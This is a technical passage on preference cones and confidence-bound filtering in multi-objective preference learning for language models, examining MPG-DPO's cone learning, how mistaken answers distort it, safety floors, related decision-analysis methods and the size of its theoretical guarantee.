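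People may find it easier to state a minimum weight for each quality. Ararat and Tekin require each of two objectives to have at least a share α of the total weight. They apply this to four radiotherapy plans with scores (0.8, −0.3), (0.9, −0.5), (0, 0) and (1, −1), where the second score is damage to healthy tissue, counted as negative. With α at about 0.29, it is enough to compare the plans at the weights (0.29, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.29), because any weights in between are averages of these two. The first plan scores 0.02 and 0.48, so it dominates both the plan that does nothing, which scores 0 and 0, and the plan that destroys everything, which scores −0.42 and 0.42. The second plan scores −0.09 and 0.49, so neither it nor the first plan dominates the other, and both are kept.

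A doctor would hope for that choice, but it depends on α. The first plan beats doing nothing only if α is above 0.27, so if the doctor had said "at least a quarter", doing nothing would still be on the list.

Both approaches require the user to quantify their preferences before comparing any responses. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by estimating the cone from the user's past choices.

### Earlier work on cones and incomplete preferences

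Wiecek traces preference cones to a 1974 paper by Yu, which proposed modeling a decision maker's preferences with convex cones and used them to define nondominated solutions. Yu's domination cones contain the changes for the worse, so reversing the sign of every vector in one gives the preference cone. Zhang and colleagues instead cite Censor's *Pareto optimality in multiobjective problems* (1977), which uses cones of directions and their duals to derive conditions for Pareto optimality. Those cones describe directions that reduce the objectives or that the constraints allow. Yu's work is the closer precedent because it models what a person prefers.

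Economists have also questioned whether people can compare every pair of options. Classical utility theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory, questioned this assumption themselves. The paper also cites Aumann's 1962 argument that making people decide when they cannot choose violates their rationality.

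*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) drops completeness and keeps the other standard axioms for preferences over lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible prize. It proves that a person with such preferences has a set of utility functions instead of one, and that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Replacing the utility functions with weight vectors and the probabilities with scores gives the interpretation of cone dominance above.

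The theorem does not show that people's preferences over scores form a cone. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities because of the independence axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which of the two is better. There is no comparable reason for a gain of 0.1 in a judge's style score to be worth the same everywhere on the scale.

A developer can assume that the user has exact weights and that the cone represents what is known about them so far. A human comparison of two incomparable responses, B and D, then reveals an existing preference. On Aumann's view, the user may have no preference between B and D, in which case a forced answer would be arbitrary, and treating it as a new preferred direction would make the cone too large. Drago and colleagues would let people answer that two options are incomparable, as distinct from equally good,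 but this makes training harder. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model of such answers that behaves sensibly for extreme differences can have a loss that is convex in the difference between the options' utilities, so training may settle on a suboptimal solution.

### When exchange rates change

A cone applies the same exchange rate from every starting point and at every size. Suppose a sixth answer, F, scores (0.6, 1.0, 0.8). Compared with A, it loses 0.3 on correctness and gains 0.6 on style. This is three times the exchange the user accepted, so F dominates A. But many people who would accept a drop from nine passing tests in ten to eight would not accept a drop to six.

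A person who judges an answer by its worst quality would choose response Z at (0.45, 0.45) over both X at (1, 0) and Y at (0, 1). These choices give the directions (−0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.55), which add up to (−0.1, −0.1), so getting worse on both dimensions would count as an improvement. The trade-offs also break Wiecek's condition, since their product is about 1.5. The person is still consistent, because the exchange rate they accept depends on which quality is currently weaker, but no useful cone can represent both choices.

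One remedy is to transform each score before applying the cone. If equal percentage losses of correctness matter equally, the developer can use the logarithm of the correctness score. The accepted exchange, a drop in correctness from 0.9 to 0.8 for a gain of 0.2 on style, then becomes a loss of 0.118 for the same gain. At that rate, a gain of 0.6 on style justifies a loss of up to 0.353. The fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is a loss of 0.405, so F no longer dominates A, although B still does. The developer has to justify using the logarithm, though, and decide how to handle a response that passes no tests, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

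Wiecek also describes variable cones, which Yu proposed in 1974. These assign a different cone to each score vector. They fit the idea that a small gain on a weak dimension may justify a loss on a strong one, while the same gain on a strong dimension may not. However, variable cones lose the simple properties of an ordinary cone. If the cone at X contains the change to Y, and the cone at Y contains the change back to X, each response beats the other and the filter deletes both. Round cones, which need infinitely many inequalities, do not resolve the original objection, because the same cone still applies everywhere.

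### When a judge uses a different scale

Unlike Pareto dominance, a cone ordering depends on the distances between scores. Suppose a more lenient judge ranks the five answers in the same order on style but gives A 0.55 instead of 0.4. A now survives the cone filter because B's style lead has shrunk to 0.15, which is too small to offset A's 0.1 lead on correctness.

Linear changes of scale don't affect the results as long as the developer adjusts the cone to match. For example, if every style score is halved, the direction (−1, 2, 0) becomes (−1, 1, 0). If a judge is lenient only at the bottom of the scale, no such correction exists, because the same trade-off then corresponds to different score changes at different points on the scale. Developers should therefore be wary of reusing a user's cone after replacing the judge or retraining a reward model.

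Weuste and Stiglmayr describe a cone for scores that are ordered categories, which doesn't require the developer to specify how much worse one category is than another. Suppose a judge labels the faults in a response as minor, serious or critical. The first response has two minor faults and one serious fault, and the second has one of each kind. Comparing the number of faults in each category leaves the responses incomparable, because the second has fewer minor faults but more critical ones. The ordinal cone instead compares the total number of faults, the number that are at least serious, and the number that are critical. These are 3, 1 and 0 for the first response and 3, 2 and 1 for the second, so the first dominates.

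### Safety first and safety floors

Some developers would refuse to trade safety for anything. They can express this with a lexicographic order, in which the safer response always wins, and correctness and then style break ties. This order has all the properties used to build the cone, because it is transitive and whether a change counts as an improvement doesn't depend on the starting point or the size of the change. The directions it prefers therefore form a convex cone, but no matrix W can describe that cone.

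To see this, take the change (−1, 0, ε), which gives up all correctness for a safety gain of ε. The lexicographic order counts it as an improvement for every positive ε. Any inequalities of the form Wx ≥ 0 that hold for all of these changes also hold for their limit as ε goes to zero, (−1, 0, 0), which is a pure loss. The cone is therefore not closed. Emmerich and Deutz credit Noghin with the result that only polyhedral cones, those given by a finite W, produce partial orders with translation and multiplication invariance. As they word it, the claim is too strong, since the lexicographic order is a counterexample.

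Weights fail for the same reason. Any positive weight on correctness lets a large gain in correctness outweigh a tiny loss of safety, and a weight of zero prevents correctness from breaking ties. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* proves a more general version of this for sets of utility functions, which can represent a preference only if it satisfies a continuity condition that the lexicographic order violates. In *The Structure of Admissible Points with Respect to Cone Dominance*, Bitran and Magnanti analyse cones that are not closed, but they assume that some weight vector makes every preferred direction a strict improvement, and no such vector exists for the lexicographic order. *Value functions, domination cones and proper efficiency in multicriteria optimization* (1990) finds that cones built without an explicit value function must also have such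 a vector.

A weighted sum can give safety strict priority when safety scores come in fixed steps. Suppose the steps are 0.1 and the other two scores lie between 0 and 1. With a weight of 21 on safety and 1 on each of the others, one step of safety adds 2.1 to the weighted sum, while the other two scores together can change it by at most 2. Safety then decides every pair in which it differs. No fixed weights can guarantee this if the reward model's safety scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

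But few people probably want a literal "safety first" rule. In the coding example it selects D, which fails half its tests, because D scores 0.9 on safety and B scores 0.8. Correctness matters only when safety scores tie exactly, so with a reward model that almost never produces exact ties, it would hardly ever matter.

People more often have in mind a floor, such as a rule that any answer scoring below 0.7 on safety is unacceptable. No cone can express a floor, because a floor breaks translation invariance. Under this rule, a 0.1 drop in safety in exchange for better code may be acceptable from 0.9 but not from 0.75, because the score would then fall to 0.65.

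A developer can instead apply the floor before the cone. A floor of 0.7 removes E, and the cone then filters the remaining responses as before. A floor on correctness would remove the refusal that survived Pareto filtering only because it had the highest safety score. A suitable trade-off could also remove it. If the user accepts losing 0.1 of safety for 0.5 of correctness, D dominates a refusal that passes no tests, scores 1.0 on safety and is no better than D on style.

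Applying the cone and the safety floor in a different order can change the result. Suppose the user accepts losing 0.1 of safety to gain 0.1 of correctness, and the only candidates are C, at (0.7, 0.6, 0.7), and a new answer G, at (0.9, 0.6, 0.65). G dominates C under this cone. Applying the cone first removes C, and the floor then removes G, leaving no candidates. C survives if the floor is applied first, because the floor removes G before it can be compared with C. This cannot happen with Pareto dominance, or with any cone that rules out losses of safety, because a dominating response is then at least as safe as the one it removes and passes the floor if the other does.

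## Learning a person's cone from past choices

A person's past choices show which trade-offs they accept. If the coding user picks B over A, they accept a loss of 0.1 on correctness for a gain of 0.3 on style. Subtracting the rejected response's scores from the chosen one's gives this exchange as a preferred direction:

$$B - A = (-0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0)$$

If the user picks responses by a weighted sum and makes no mistakes, this choice means that correctness has at most three times the weight of style. A refusal can give a lower bound. If the user keeps A when the alternative offers only 0.15 more style for the same loss of correctness, the direction is (0.1, −0.15, 0), so correctness has at least 1.5 times the weight of style.

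Each new choice can rule out more weight vectors, but error-free choices never rule out the user's true one, which stays in the dual cone. So whenever one response dominates another under the learned cone, the user's weighted sum scores the dominating response at least as high. This guarantee can fail if a choice is wrong or if the user does not choose by a weighted sum.

### How MPG-DPO builds the cone

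In MPG-DPO, Zhang and colleagues update the cone after every human comparison:

1. Subtract the rejected response's automated scores from the chosen one's, and skip the update if the scores are identical.
2. Divide the difference by its length, which gives a direction g of length 1.
3. Compare g with the rows of the current W, which also have length 1. Discard g if every row favours the opposite change, −g, by more than a threshold τ, set to 0.1 by default.
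4. Generate the new cone from all the directions kept so far.
5. Compute the new W from the cone.

Dividing by the length does not change the cone, but it makes τ correspond to a fixed angle. With τ at 0.1, the algorithm discards a choice only if −g lies more than about 5.7 degrees inside every boundary of the cone, which means the user chose a response that ranks clearly lower under the cone. The division also removes the size of the difference, so a choice between two nearly identical responses counts as much as one between very different responses, although people are more likely to make mistakes when the responses are similar.

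The last step uses the double-description method, which Motzkin and colleagues published in 1953. It maintains a list of weight vectors that generate the dual cone and updates the list for one preferred direction at a time. It keeps the weight vectors under which the new direction is an improvement or neutral, and removes those under which it is a loss. For each neighbouring pair of one kept and one removed vector, it adds the mixture of the two under which the direction is neutral.

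The coding user's cone starts with the axis directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each a pure gain on one dimension. These allow all nonnegative weights, so the list of weight vectors starts with the same three vectors. The user also accepted the exchange (−1, 2, 0). Its products with the three weight vectors are −1, 2 and 0, so the method removes (1, 0, 0), whose product is negative, and keeps the other two. Adding twice (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) gives (2, 1, 0), under which the exchange is neutral, so this vector joins the list. The list is now (0, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the rows of W in the earlier example.

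The number of rows can grow quickly as directions are added, so Zhang and colleagues cap it at eight by default. Each dropped row removes a requirement and makes the cone larger than the user's choices justify. Without the row (0, 0, 1), for example, the coding user's cone would not depend on safety at all.

### Better on every score, but not dominant

The published equation for the cone uses only directions from past choices, not the axis directions. After the single choice of B over A, the cone contains only multiples of (−0.1, 0.3, 0). B scores 0.1 higher than C on every dimension, but (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is not one of those multiples, so B does not dominate C.

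The filter can't remove any responses at this stage because it requires a clear advantage under every row of W, and W still allows both a positive and a negative weight on safety. No response can have an advantage under both. In general, the kept directions must span all the dimensions before the filter can remove anything, so five dimensions require at least five choices. Until then, the check in step 3 can't discard anything either, for the same reason, so all of the earliest answers are used to build the cone. Zhang and colleagues shorten this phase by computing an initial W from comparisons labelled before training.

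Adding the axis directions to the cone would make every Pareto-dominated response cone-dominated from the start, but it also means assuming that a higher score is never worse. That assumption is safe for correctness but less safe for conciseness, one of the five qualities Zhang and colleagues score, because some users want long answers. A cone learned without the axis directions can reflect that preference.

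### What one wrong answer does

This example again uses the coding user's W, with the axis directions included. The user sees B next to a response at (1.0, 0.2, 0.8), which passes every test but is barely readable. They prefer B but click the other response by mistake, so the recorded direction is (0.2, −0.5, 0).

This answer implies that correctness has at least 2.5 times the weight of style, but the accepted exchange limits it to twice. Both can hold only if correctness and style have zero weight. MPG-DPO's check still keeps the answer, because it discards a direction only when every row opposes it by more than 0.1. After scaling to length 1, the row (0, 1, 0) opposes the direction by 0.93, the row (2, 1, 0) by 0.08, and the safety row by 0, because the two responses are equally safe. Setting τ to 0 would not change this, because the safety row is neutral.

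The double-description method then removes (0, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), since the new direction is a loss under both. The direction isn't a gain under any row, so the method has no rows to combine into new ones, and only (0, 0, 1) remains. Adding the accepted exchange (−0.2, 0.4, 0) to the new, mistaken direction gives (0, −0.1, 0), so a pure loss of style now counts as a preferred direction. A slightly larger exchange, (−0.25, 0.5, 0), gives a pure loss of correctness in the same way. Pure gains are also in the cone, so changes in correctness and style no longer matter.

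D, the safest of the five answers, therefore eliminates the other four, and a refusal with a safety score of 1.0 would eliminate D as well. Leaving out the axis directions would not fix this, because the exchange and the mistake would then generate a cone that contains every joint loss of correctness and style but no pure gain, so lower scores would count as better.

Zhang and colleagues keep the previous cone if an update would leave no admissible weights except zero. This safeguard does not apply here because the safety weight is still admissible.

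Later answers cannot correct the cone because a direction that passes the check stays in it permanently. The check may also start to reject correct answers. For example, if the user later chose B over D, the direction would be (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). The only remaining row opposes this direction by 0.27 after scaling, so MPG-DPO would discard the choice as inconsistent.

A stricter check would discard g whenever −g already lies in the cone, which means no row favours g. It would have caught the mistake, because (−0.2, 0.5, 0) is in the coding user's cone. It would also keep a pointed cone pointed, so pure gains and pure losses could never both count as improvements. But it gives priority to earlier answers. If the mistaken answer had come before the accepted exchange, the check would have kept the mistake and discarded the exchange.

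Most wrong answers do less harm than this one, but each one that enters the cone excludes the user's real weights from the dual cone. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance that 20 answers contain no mistake is 12%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee is relative to the learned cone and that recovering a user's true cone requires additional conditions. They also report that the filter removed more responses as training went on, and attribute this to the cone holding more information about preferences. Contradictory answers also enlarge the cone, so a developer can't determine the cause from a rising removal rate alone.

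Honest answers from different people can produce the same contradiction. One user might give up 0.1 of correctness for 0.2 of style, while another gives up 0.5 of style for 0.2 of correctness. Each user is consistent, but a cone built from both sets of choices leaves weight only on safety. The two trade-offs also break Wiecek's condition, because their ratios, 0.5 and 2.5, multiply to 1.25, which is more than 1. A single user may behave like two people if they want correct code at work and clear code for teaching. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one language model gave both the initial comparisons and the later ones. A developer who instead begins with a public dataset with many annotators should expect conflicts from the start.

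### Interactive methods from decision analysis

Researchers in decision analysis had been learning trade-offs from pairwise choices since the 1970s. In Zionts and Wallenius (1976), in *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, a program proposes a solution and asks whether the decision maker likes certain trade-offs. Kaliszewski and Zionts (2004), in *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm*, describe the procedure in detail. The program picks some weights, finds the option with the highest weighted sum, and asks the person to compare it with neighbouring options. If two options are too similar to compare, the person says instead whether they like the change from one to the other. Either answer becomes a linear constraint on the weights:

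$$\lambda \cdot (\text{chosen} - \text{rejected}) > 0$$

The program then picks new weights that satisfy all the constraints and proposes another option. These are the same constraints that a chosen direction places on the dual cone in MPG-DPO, except that the inequality here is strict.

The method does not model mistakes, and its constraints can contradict each other even when the person makes none. *Interactive multicriteria linear programming*, which extends the method, explains that the constraints describe a weighted sum, which only approximates a person whose exchange rates between objectives vary with the objectives' levels. As answers accumulate, the constraints become inconsistent, and the program has to drop some of them, losing the information they held. Dropping constraints lets the method continue with usable weights, whereas MPG-DPO has no step for removing a direction it has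 accepted.

In *Solving the Discrete Multiple Criteria Problem using Convex Cones* (1984), Korhonen, Wallenius and Zionts assume only that the user's value function is increasing and quasi-concave, not that it is a weighted sum. Quasi-concave means that a mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse of the two. Suppose the user prefers B to A, and let Q be a point further along the line from B through A. A is then a mixture of B and Q, so it is at least as good as the worse of them. Since B is better than A, the worse one must be Q, and A is at least as good as Q. A filter can therefore discard Q and anything that scores no higher than Q on any dimension.

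In the coding example, the line from B through A continues to (1.0, 0.1, 0.8). A response at that point passes the last test but is almost unreadable, and the method rules it out after one choice. Unlike a preference cone, the method does not assume that the person would welcome the same exchange from every starting point.

This weaker assumption also covers a person who judges a response by its worst quality, whose choices no useful preference cone could represent. *Using convex preference cones in multiple criteria decision making and related fields* (Nasrabadi, Dehnokhalaji and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear program that tests whether a person's choices fit a quasi-concave value function. For each rejected option, the program looks for nonnegative weights under which everything chosen over that option scores higher. These weights may differ between rejected options. Somebody who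 turns down (2, 2) for both (1, 2.5) and (2.5, 1) fails the test, because the two changes add up to (−0.5, −0.5), a loss on both scores. A failure alone does not tell the developer whether one of the choices was a mistake or the person likes extremes.

A wrong answer also does less damage in this method. If the user mistakenly chose (1.0, 0.2, 0.8) over B, the program would discard B and the options in or below the region beyond it. A and D would remain, whereas the mistake led MPG-DPO's cone to remove everything except D. However, the method doesn't restore discarded options, and it assumes that the person answers without error.

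A local conclusion settles fewer new pairs. The choice of B over A shows that responses on or above the line between them are at least as good as A, and that those in or below the region beyond A are no better than A. It can settle a new pair only if one response falls in each area. This matters less when the options form a fixed list. Nasrabadi and colleagues report tests in which about 20 comparisons were enough to find the preferred option among 100 or 150, scored on four criteria. A language model produces new candidates for every prompt, so a developer needs conclusions that carry over to new prompts.

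The computations are close to those in MPG-DPO. The 1984 method solves a linear program for each option it tries to eliminate. *Dual cone approach to convex-cone dominance in multiple criteria decision making* (Korhonen, Soleimani-damaneh and Wallenius, 2016) replaced this with a more tractable approach based on the dual cone. Nasrabadi and colleagues describe this approach as finding the weight vectors that generate the dual cone and checking the option against each one. The definition restricts these vectors to nonnegative weights, which has the same effect as adding the axis directions missing from MPG-DPO's equation.

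Robust ordinal regression, a later family of methods, passes each score through its own curve, which can bend but never fall, and adds up the results. A linear program identifies the combinations of curves that fit all of a person's choices. One option is "necessarily" preferred to another if it does at least as well under every such combination, and "possibly" preferred if it does so under at least one. The necessary relation corresponds to cone dominance, with curves in place of weights.

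Curves can fit combinations of answers that no set of positive weights can. The coding user might accept a drop from nine passing tests to eight in exchange for 0.2 more style, and still choose an ugly program that passes all ten over a readable one that passes eight. Both choices make sense if the tenth test is worth far more than the ninth. So the answer that looked like a slip could have been deliberate, and robust ordinal regression would use it to adjust the correctness curve.

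If no curves fit, the method identifies small sets of conflicting answers, and the person can revise them or continue with the inconsistency. It assigns no probabilities, so firm and hesitant answers carry equal weight. Because of the extra freedom, it needs more answers than a cone would to settle the same number of pairs. Reviewing contradictions is practical for a committee ranking a few dozen projects, but seems impractical for a user rating chatbot responses.

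### Methods that allow for mistakes

Another solution is to treat every answer as evidence that might be wrong. In 1984, *Inferring Preferences in Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Using a Logistic Regression Model* proposed this as an alternative to Zionts and Wallenius's method, for people whose preferences are inconsistent or don't fit a simple utility model. Applied to score vectors, it is a Bradley–Terry model in which the difference between two rewards is a weighted sum of score differences:

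$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(v \cdot (a-b)\big)$$

The program finds the v that makes the observed choices most likely. The ratios between the entries of v give the trade-offs. Larger entries make the predicted choices more certain, so the size of v shows how reliable the answers are. A contradictory answer shifts the estimate, but many correct answers can outweigh it. The fit still needs either enough data or a requirement that the weights be nonnegative. Given only the accepted exchange and the mistaken click, an unrestricted fit would assign negative weights to correctness and style, because such weights explain both choices.

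This approach loses the distinction between settled and open comparisons, because a single v ranks every pair of responses, including pairs for which the user's choices provide almost no evidence. To restore the distinction, a developer would have to add a confidence region around v, and could then treat the weights in that region as admissible. Zhang and colleagues compared MPG-DPO with other methods, including a Bradley–Terry fit that used the pair expected to reveal most about the weights. The fit did worse than the learned cone, so contradictions evidently did not ruin the cone in that experiment. However, the simulated user was a single language model, which may well be more consistent than a person.

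AMPLe, the method in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024), keeps the uncertainty by assigning a probability to every possible weight vector. It starts by treating all nonnegative weights that sum to 1 as equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every weight vector that agrees with the answer by 1 − γ and that of every vector that disagrees by γ, where γ is above 0 and below 0.5, then rescales the probabilities. If γ were 0, each answer would eliminate all the weights that disagree with it, as in a cone, and a single mistaken answer would rule out the user's real weights.

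Suppose γ is 0.1 and the coding user twice gives up 0.1 correctness for 0.2 style and makes the mistaken click once. Weights that fit only the two correct answers are multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Those that fit only the mistake are multiplied by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and those that fit none of the three by 0.001. The real weights are then nine times as probable as those that fit only the mistake. With only one correct answer, the two groups would have been equally probable.

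Under this rule, the most probable weights are those that contradict the fewest answers, whatever the value of γ, which helps explain why Oh and colleagues found the results insensitive to γ. They also tried the ordinary Bayesian update, which uses the logistic curve with a fixed reliability. They prove that this update's estimate may never reach the true weights when questions are chosen at random, and in their experiments it drifted towards putting all the weight on one quality.

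Oh and colleagues tested AMPLe on simulated users who weighed qualities such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. At one noise setting, these users answered wrongly about 10% of the time on an assistant task and 20% on a summarisation task. AMPLe's estimates were closer to the true weights than the ordinary update's at every noise level tested. When both methods chose their questions actively, responses generated from AMPLe's estimates beat those from the ordinary update in 84% of comparisons. With four qualities and moderate noise, the estimate converged within 40 questions. These tests favour AMPLe because the simulated users chose by a fixed weighted sum, as the method assumes. Oh and colleagues list the fixed weights as a limitation, because real preferences can shift with the situation.

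AMPLe shows the user the pair of responses for which their choice is hardest to predict, so that either choice lowers the probability of about half the remaining possibilities. Zhang and colleagues object that the pair may include responses that other candidates dominate. In the coding example, E scores higher on correctness and C on style and safety, so the user's choice between them would give some information about the weights. But B dominates C and A dominates E, so the user would be comparing two responses that could already be ruled out. AMPLe could avoid this by removing dominated responses first.

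Combining the two approaches creates a problem because AMPLe never rules out any weights completely. A filter that requires agreement under all possible weights can therefore remove only the responses that Pareto dominance removes. To remove more, a developer has to accept some risk, for example by discarding a response if another beats it with 95% probability. The threshold determines how many correct answers it takes to recover from a wrong one, and how many comparisons the filter saves in the meantime.

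These probabilistic methods all treat a forced choice as a noisy preference, whereas Drago and colleagues also accept "incomparable" as an answer. In their model, that answer becomes more likely as the differences between the two options vary more across dimensions. If one option is ahead by 2 on one dimension and behind by 2 on the other, the model can give "incomparable" a probability of about 82% (with a conflict sensitivity of 1 and the settings for indifference and incomparability at 0.5 and 0). However, the model learns its dimensions from the comparisons, so it would need adapting to use existing scores for correctness, style and safety.

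## Discarding a response only when the scores are certain enough

Automated scores vary by chance, as people's answers do. Suppose a program handles 90% of all possible customer names correctly, and a developer draws ten names at random as tests. The program passes nine tests on average, but the share it passes has a standard deviation of about 0.095. A language model that samples its marks can also give the same answer different marks on different runs.

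Suppose every score in the coding example has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A Pareto filter that ignored these errors would detect that B dominates C only 44% of the time. In 12% of cases, it would also wrongly find that B dominates A, because the errors had erased A's lead on correctness and put B ahead on safety. Keeping C wastes at most one comparison. Removing A is worse, because a user who needs working code tonight never sees the answer they would have chosen. A filter should therefore remove a response only when there is good evidence that another response dominates it.

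### The filter in MPG-DPO

MPG-DPO discards a response only if another candidate's lead over it exceeds the uncertainty in the scores. The judge scores only the two responses shown to the person, so the filter must predict the scores of all eight candidates. A frozen text encoder, DeBERTa-v3-base, turns each prompt and response into a vector φ of 768 features. Zhang and colleagues assume that the true score on each dimension is a weighted sum of these features, with the same weights throughout training. They also assume that the judge's errors average zero, so the filter allows for random variation but not for a judge that consistently favours, say, long answers.

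Ridge regression estimates the weights from all the responses scored so far. It minimizes the squared error on the observed scores plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps the estimate stable while there are fewer scored responses than features. A matrix V, equal to λ times the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the scored responses, records which combinations of features the data cover.

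To compare responses a and b on row w_k of W, the filter computes a predicted margin and a confidence width:

$$\hat m_k = \frac{w_k\cdot(\hat z(a)-\hat z(b))}{\lVert w_k\rVert_1}, \qquad c_k = \frac{\alpha\,\lVert\phi(a)-\phi(b)\rVert_{V^{-1}}}{\lVert w_k\rVert_1}$$

Here ẑ is the predicted score vector, and dividing by the sum of the absolute values in the row keeps every true margin between −1 and 1. The norm in the width is the square root of vᵀV⁻¹v for a vector v. It is large when a and b differ in ways that few scored responses have covered. The lower confidence bound is the margin minus the width. The filter discards b if the lower bounds for a single rival a are positive on every row.

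The factor α sets how cautious the filter is:

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\lambda}\,S + \sigma\sqrt{d\left(2\ln\frac{d}{\delta} + \ln\frac{\det V}{\det \lambda I}\right)}$$

In this formula, d is the number of dimensions, σ is the size of the random errors and S is an upper limit on the size of the true weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true margin lies within its width of the predicted one, across all rounds, pairs of responses and rows at once. Zhang and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so they accept a 10% risk that this fails at least once during training. The guarantee covers every possible row, not just those in the current W, so it still holds if the cone changes after each answer.

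A guarantee this strong requires wide bounds. Suppose, for simplicity, that every response is either like B or like C, and that each kind has its own feature, which is 1 for that kind and 0 for the other. After the judge has scored n responses of each kind, the norm in the width is √(2/(n+λ)). With three dimensions, λ = 1, σ = 0.1 and S = 2, the width on a single-dimension row is 0.38 after 100 scores of each kind. B leads C by 0.1 on every dimension, and the width doesn't fall below that until there are about 1,600 scores of each kind. In an ordinary comparison of averages, the same lead would be two standard errors above zero after only eight scores of each kind. Most of the difference comes from the term √λS, which allows for the bias that the penalty introduces and accounts for 2 of the 2.8 in α.

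### Why a tie keeps a response in

Even when the scores are known exactly, the filter can't remove every response that the cone rules out. Suppose all the widths have shrunk to zero and the filter uses the coding user's cone, whose rows are style, twice correctness plus style, and safety. The table shows how far B leads each response it dominates.

| Comparison | Style | 2 × correctness + style | Safety | Does B remove it? |
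|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
| B over E | 0.4 | 0.067 | 0.2 | yes |
| B over A | 0.3 | 0.033 | 0 | no |

A and B are equally safe, so the lower bound on the safety row cannot exceed zero, and A stays. Cone dominance requires a gain on only one row, which is why the exact cone filter left just B and D. The confidence filter leaves A, B and D, so there are three possible questions instead of one. The accepted trade-off still helps a little, because it lets the filter discard E. E ties with A on correctness, so a filter whose rows are single dimensions would keep E, but no row of this cone measures correctness alone.

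Exact ties are unlikely when a regression predicts the scores, but near ties also prevent removal for a long time. If B were safer than A by 0.001, the filter would need estimates of the safety scores accurate to within 0.001 before it could remove A, even though hardly any user would care about the difference. Near ties become more likely as the number of rows grows.

A developer could instead tolerate small losses, for example by letting B remove A if B leads clearly on one row and falls behind by at most 0.02 on any other. But if each of three responses scores 0.03 higher than the next on one row and 0.015 lower on the other two, they can remove each other in a circle and leave nothing. The developer can avoid this by removing responses one at a time and letting only those still in the pool remove others.

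### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds how often MPG-DPO shows a person a dominated response. The bound depends on two assumptions in addition to the model of the scores.

The theorem rules out ties by assuming a uniform gap, meaning that every dominated response has a nondominated rival that leads it by at least some fixed Δ > 0 on every row of W, in every round. The gap is the smallest lead in a row of the table above. C's gap is 0.1 and E's is 0.067, but A's is zero, so the coding example violates the assumption.

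The coverage assumption is needed because the regression learns only from the scores of the two chosen responses. If the rival that dominates a chosen response never appears in a chosen pair, the regression's estimates for that rival may stay uncertain, and similar dominated responses could keep passing the filter. Let q, the uncertainty of the chosen pair, be the sum of the two responses' squared norms under V⁻¹. The assumption is that the squared uncertainty of the comparison that would reveal the dominated response is at most κq, for some constant κ. Zhang and colleagues show that this holds if no candidate in the pool is much more uncertain than the chosen pair, but they note that their rule for choosing pairs doesn't ensure it.

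Under these assumptions, with λ at least 1 and with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of dominated selections in T queries is at most

$$\frac{12\,\bar\alpha^2\,\kappa\,p}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{2T}{\lambda p}\right),$$

where p is the number of features and ᾱ is an upper limit on α over the T queries. A selection here means one designated response from each pair, and the designation is arbitrary, so the same limit applies to the number of queries in which at least one of the two responses is dominated.

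The proof treats uncertainty as a budget:

1. Assume that all the confidence bounds hold. If a dominated response survives, its rival's lower bound must be zero or less on at least one row, although the rival's true lead there is at least Δ.
2. A lower bound can fall short of the true lead by at most twice the width, so the width is at least Δ/2.
3. By the coverage assumption, the chosen pair must then have an uncertainty q of at least Δ²/(4ᾱ²κ).
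4. Scoring an uncertain pair makes similar responses less uncertain later. Over T queries, the values of q can therefore add up to no more than 3p ln(1 + 2T/(λp)).
5. Dividing this total by the smallest amount that each dominated selection uses up gives the bound.

Since ᾱ² itself grows like log T, the bound grows like log² T. Going from a thousand queries to a million multiplies log² T by only four, so the bound on the share of wasted queries shrinks towards zero as T grows.

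"Dominated" here means dominated under the cone that MPG-DPO had learned just before the query. That cone may differ from the user's. After the mistaken click in the earlier example, only the safety row was left, so showing the user the safest responses would count as a success even if they were useless. With a cone too narrow to rank any pair, every selection would also count as a success, because no response would be dominated. The confidence bounds allow for errors in the scores, but the theorem does not limit how many wrong answers are used to learn the cone.

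The theorem also does not show that the trained model gets better. It counts comparisons between nondominated responses, and every pair counts equally, however much the model learns from it. The analysis uses the full cone, whereas the software limits W to at most eight rows.

### How large the bound is

A slowly growing bound can still be too large to be useful. With 768 features, a gap of 0.1 and the other constants (ᾱ, κ and λ) all set to 1, the bound is

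$$\frac{12\times 768}{0.01}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{2T}{768}\right) = 921{,}600\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{T}{384}\right).$$

This bound is larger than T until T reaches about 9.3 million, so until then the theorem allows every query to include a dominated response. At the rough crowdworker cost used earlier, $1.30 per comparison, a developer would spend about $12 million before the theorem guaranteed even one query without a dominated response.

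Holding ᾱ at 1 understates the bound, because ᾱ also grows with the number of features. When ᾱ is computed from its formula, with five dimensions, δ = 0.1, S = 1 and errors of size 0.1, the bound exceeds T until about 11 billion queries. With ᾱ held at 1, compressing the 768 features to 20 lowers this threshold from 9.3 million queries to about 240,000, provided that 20 features can still predict the scores.

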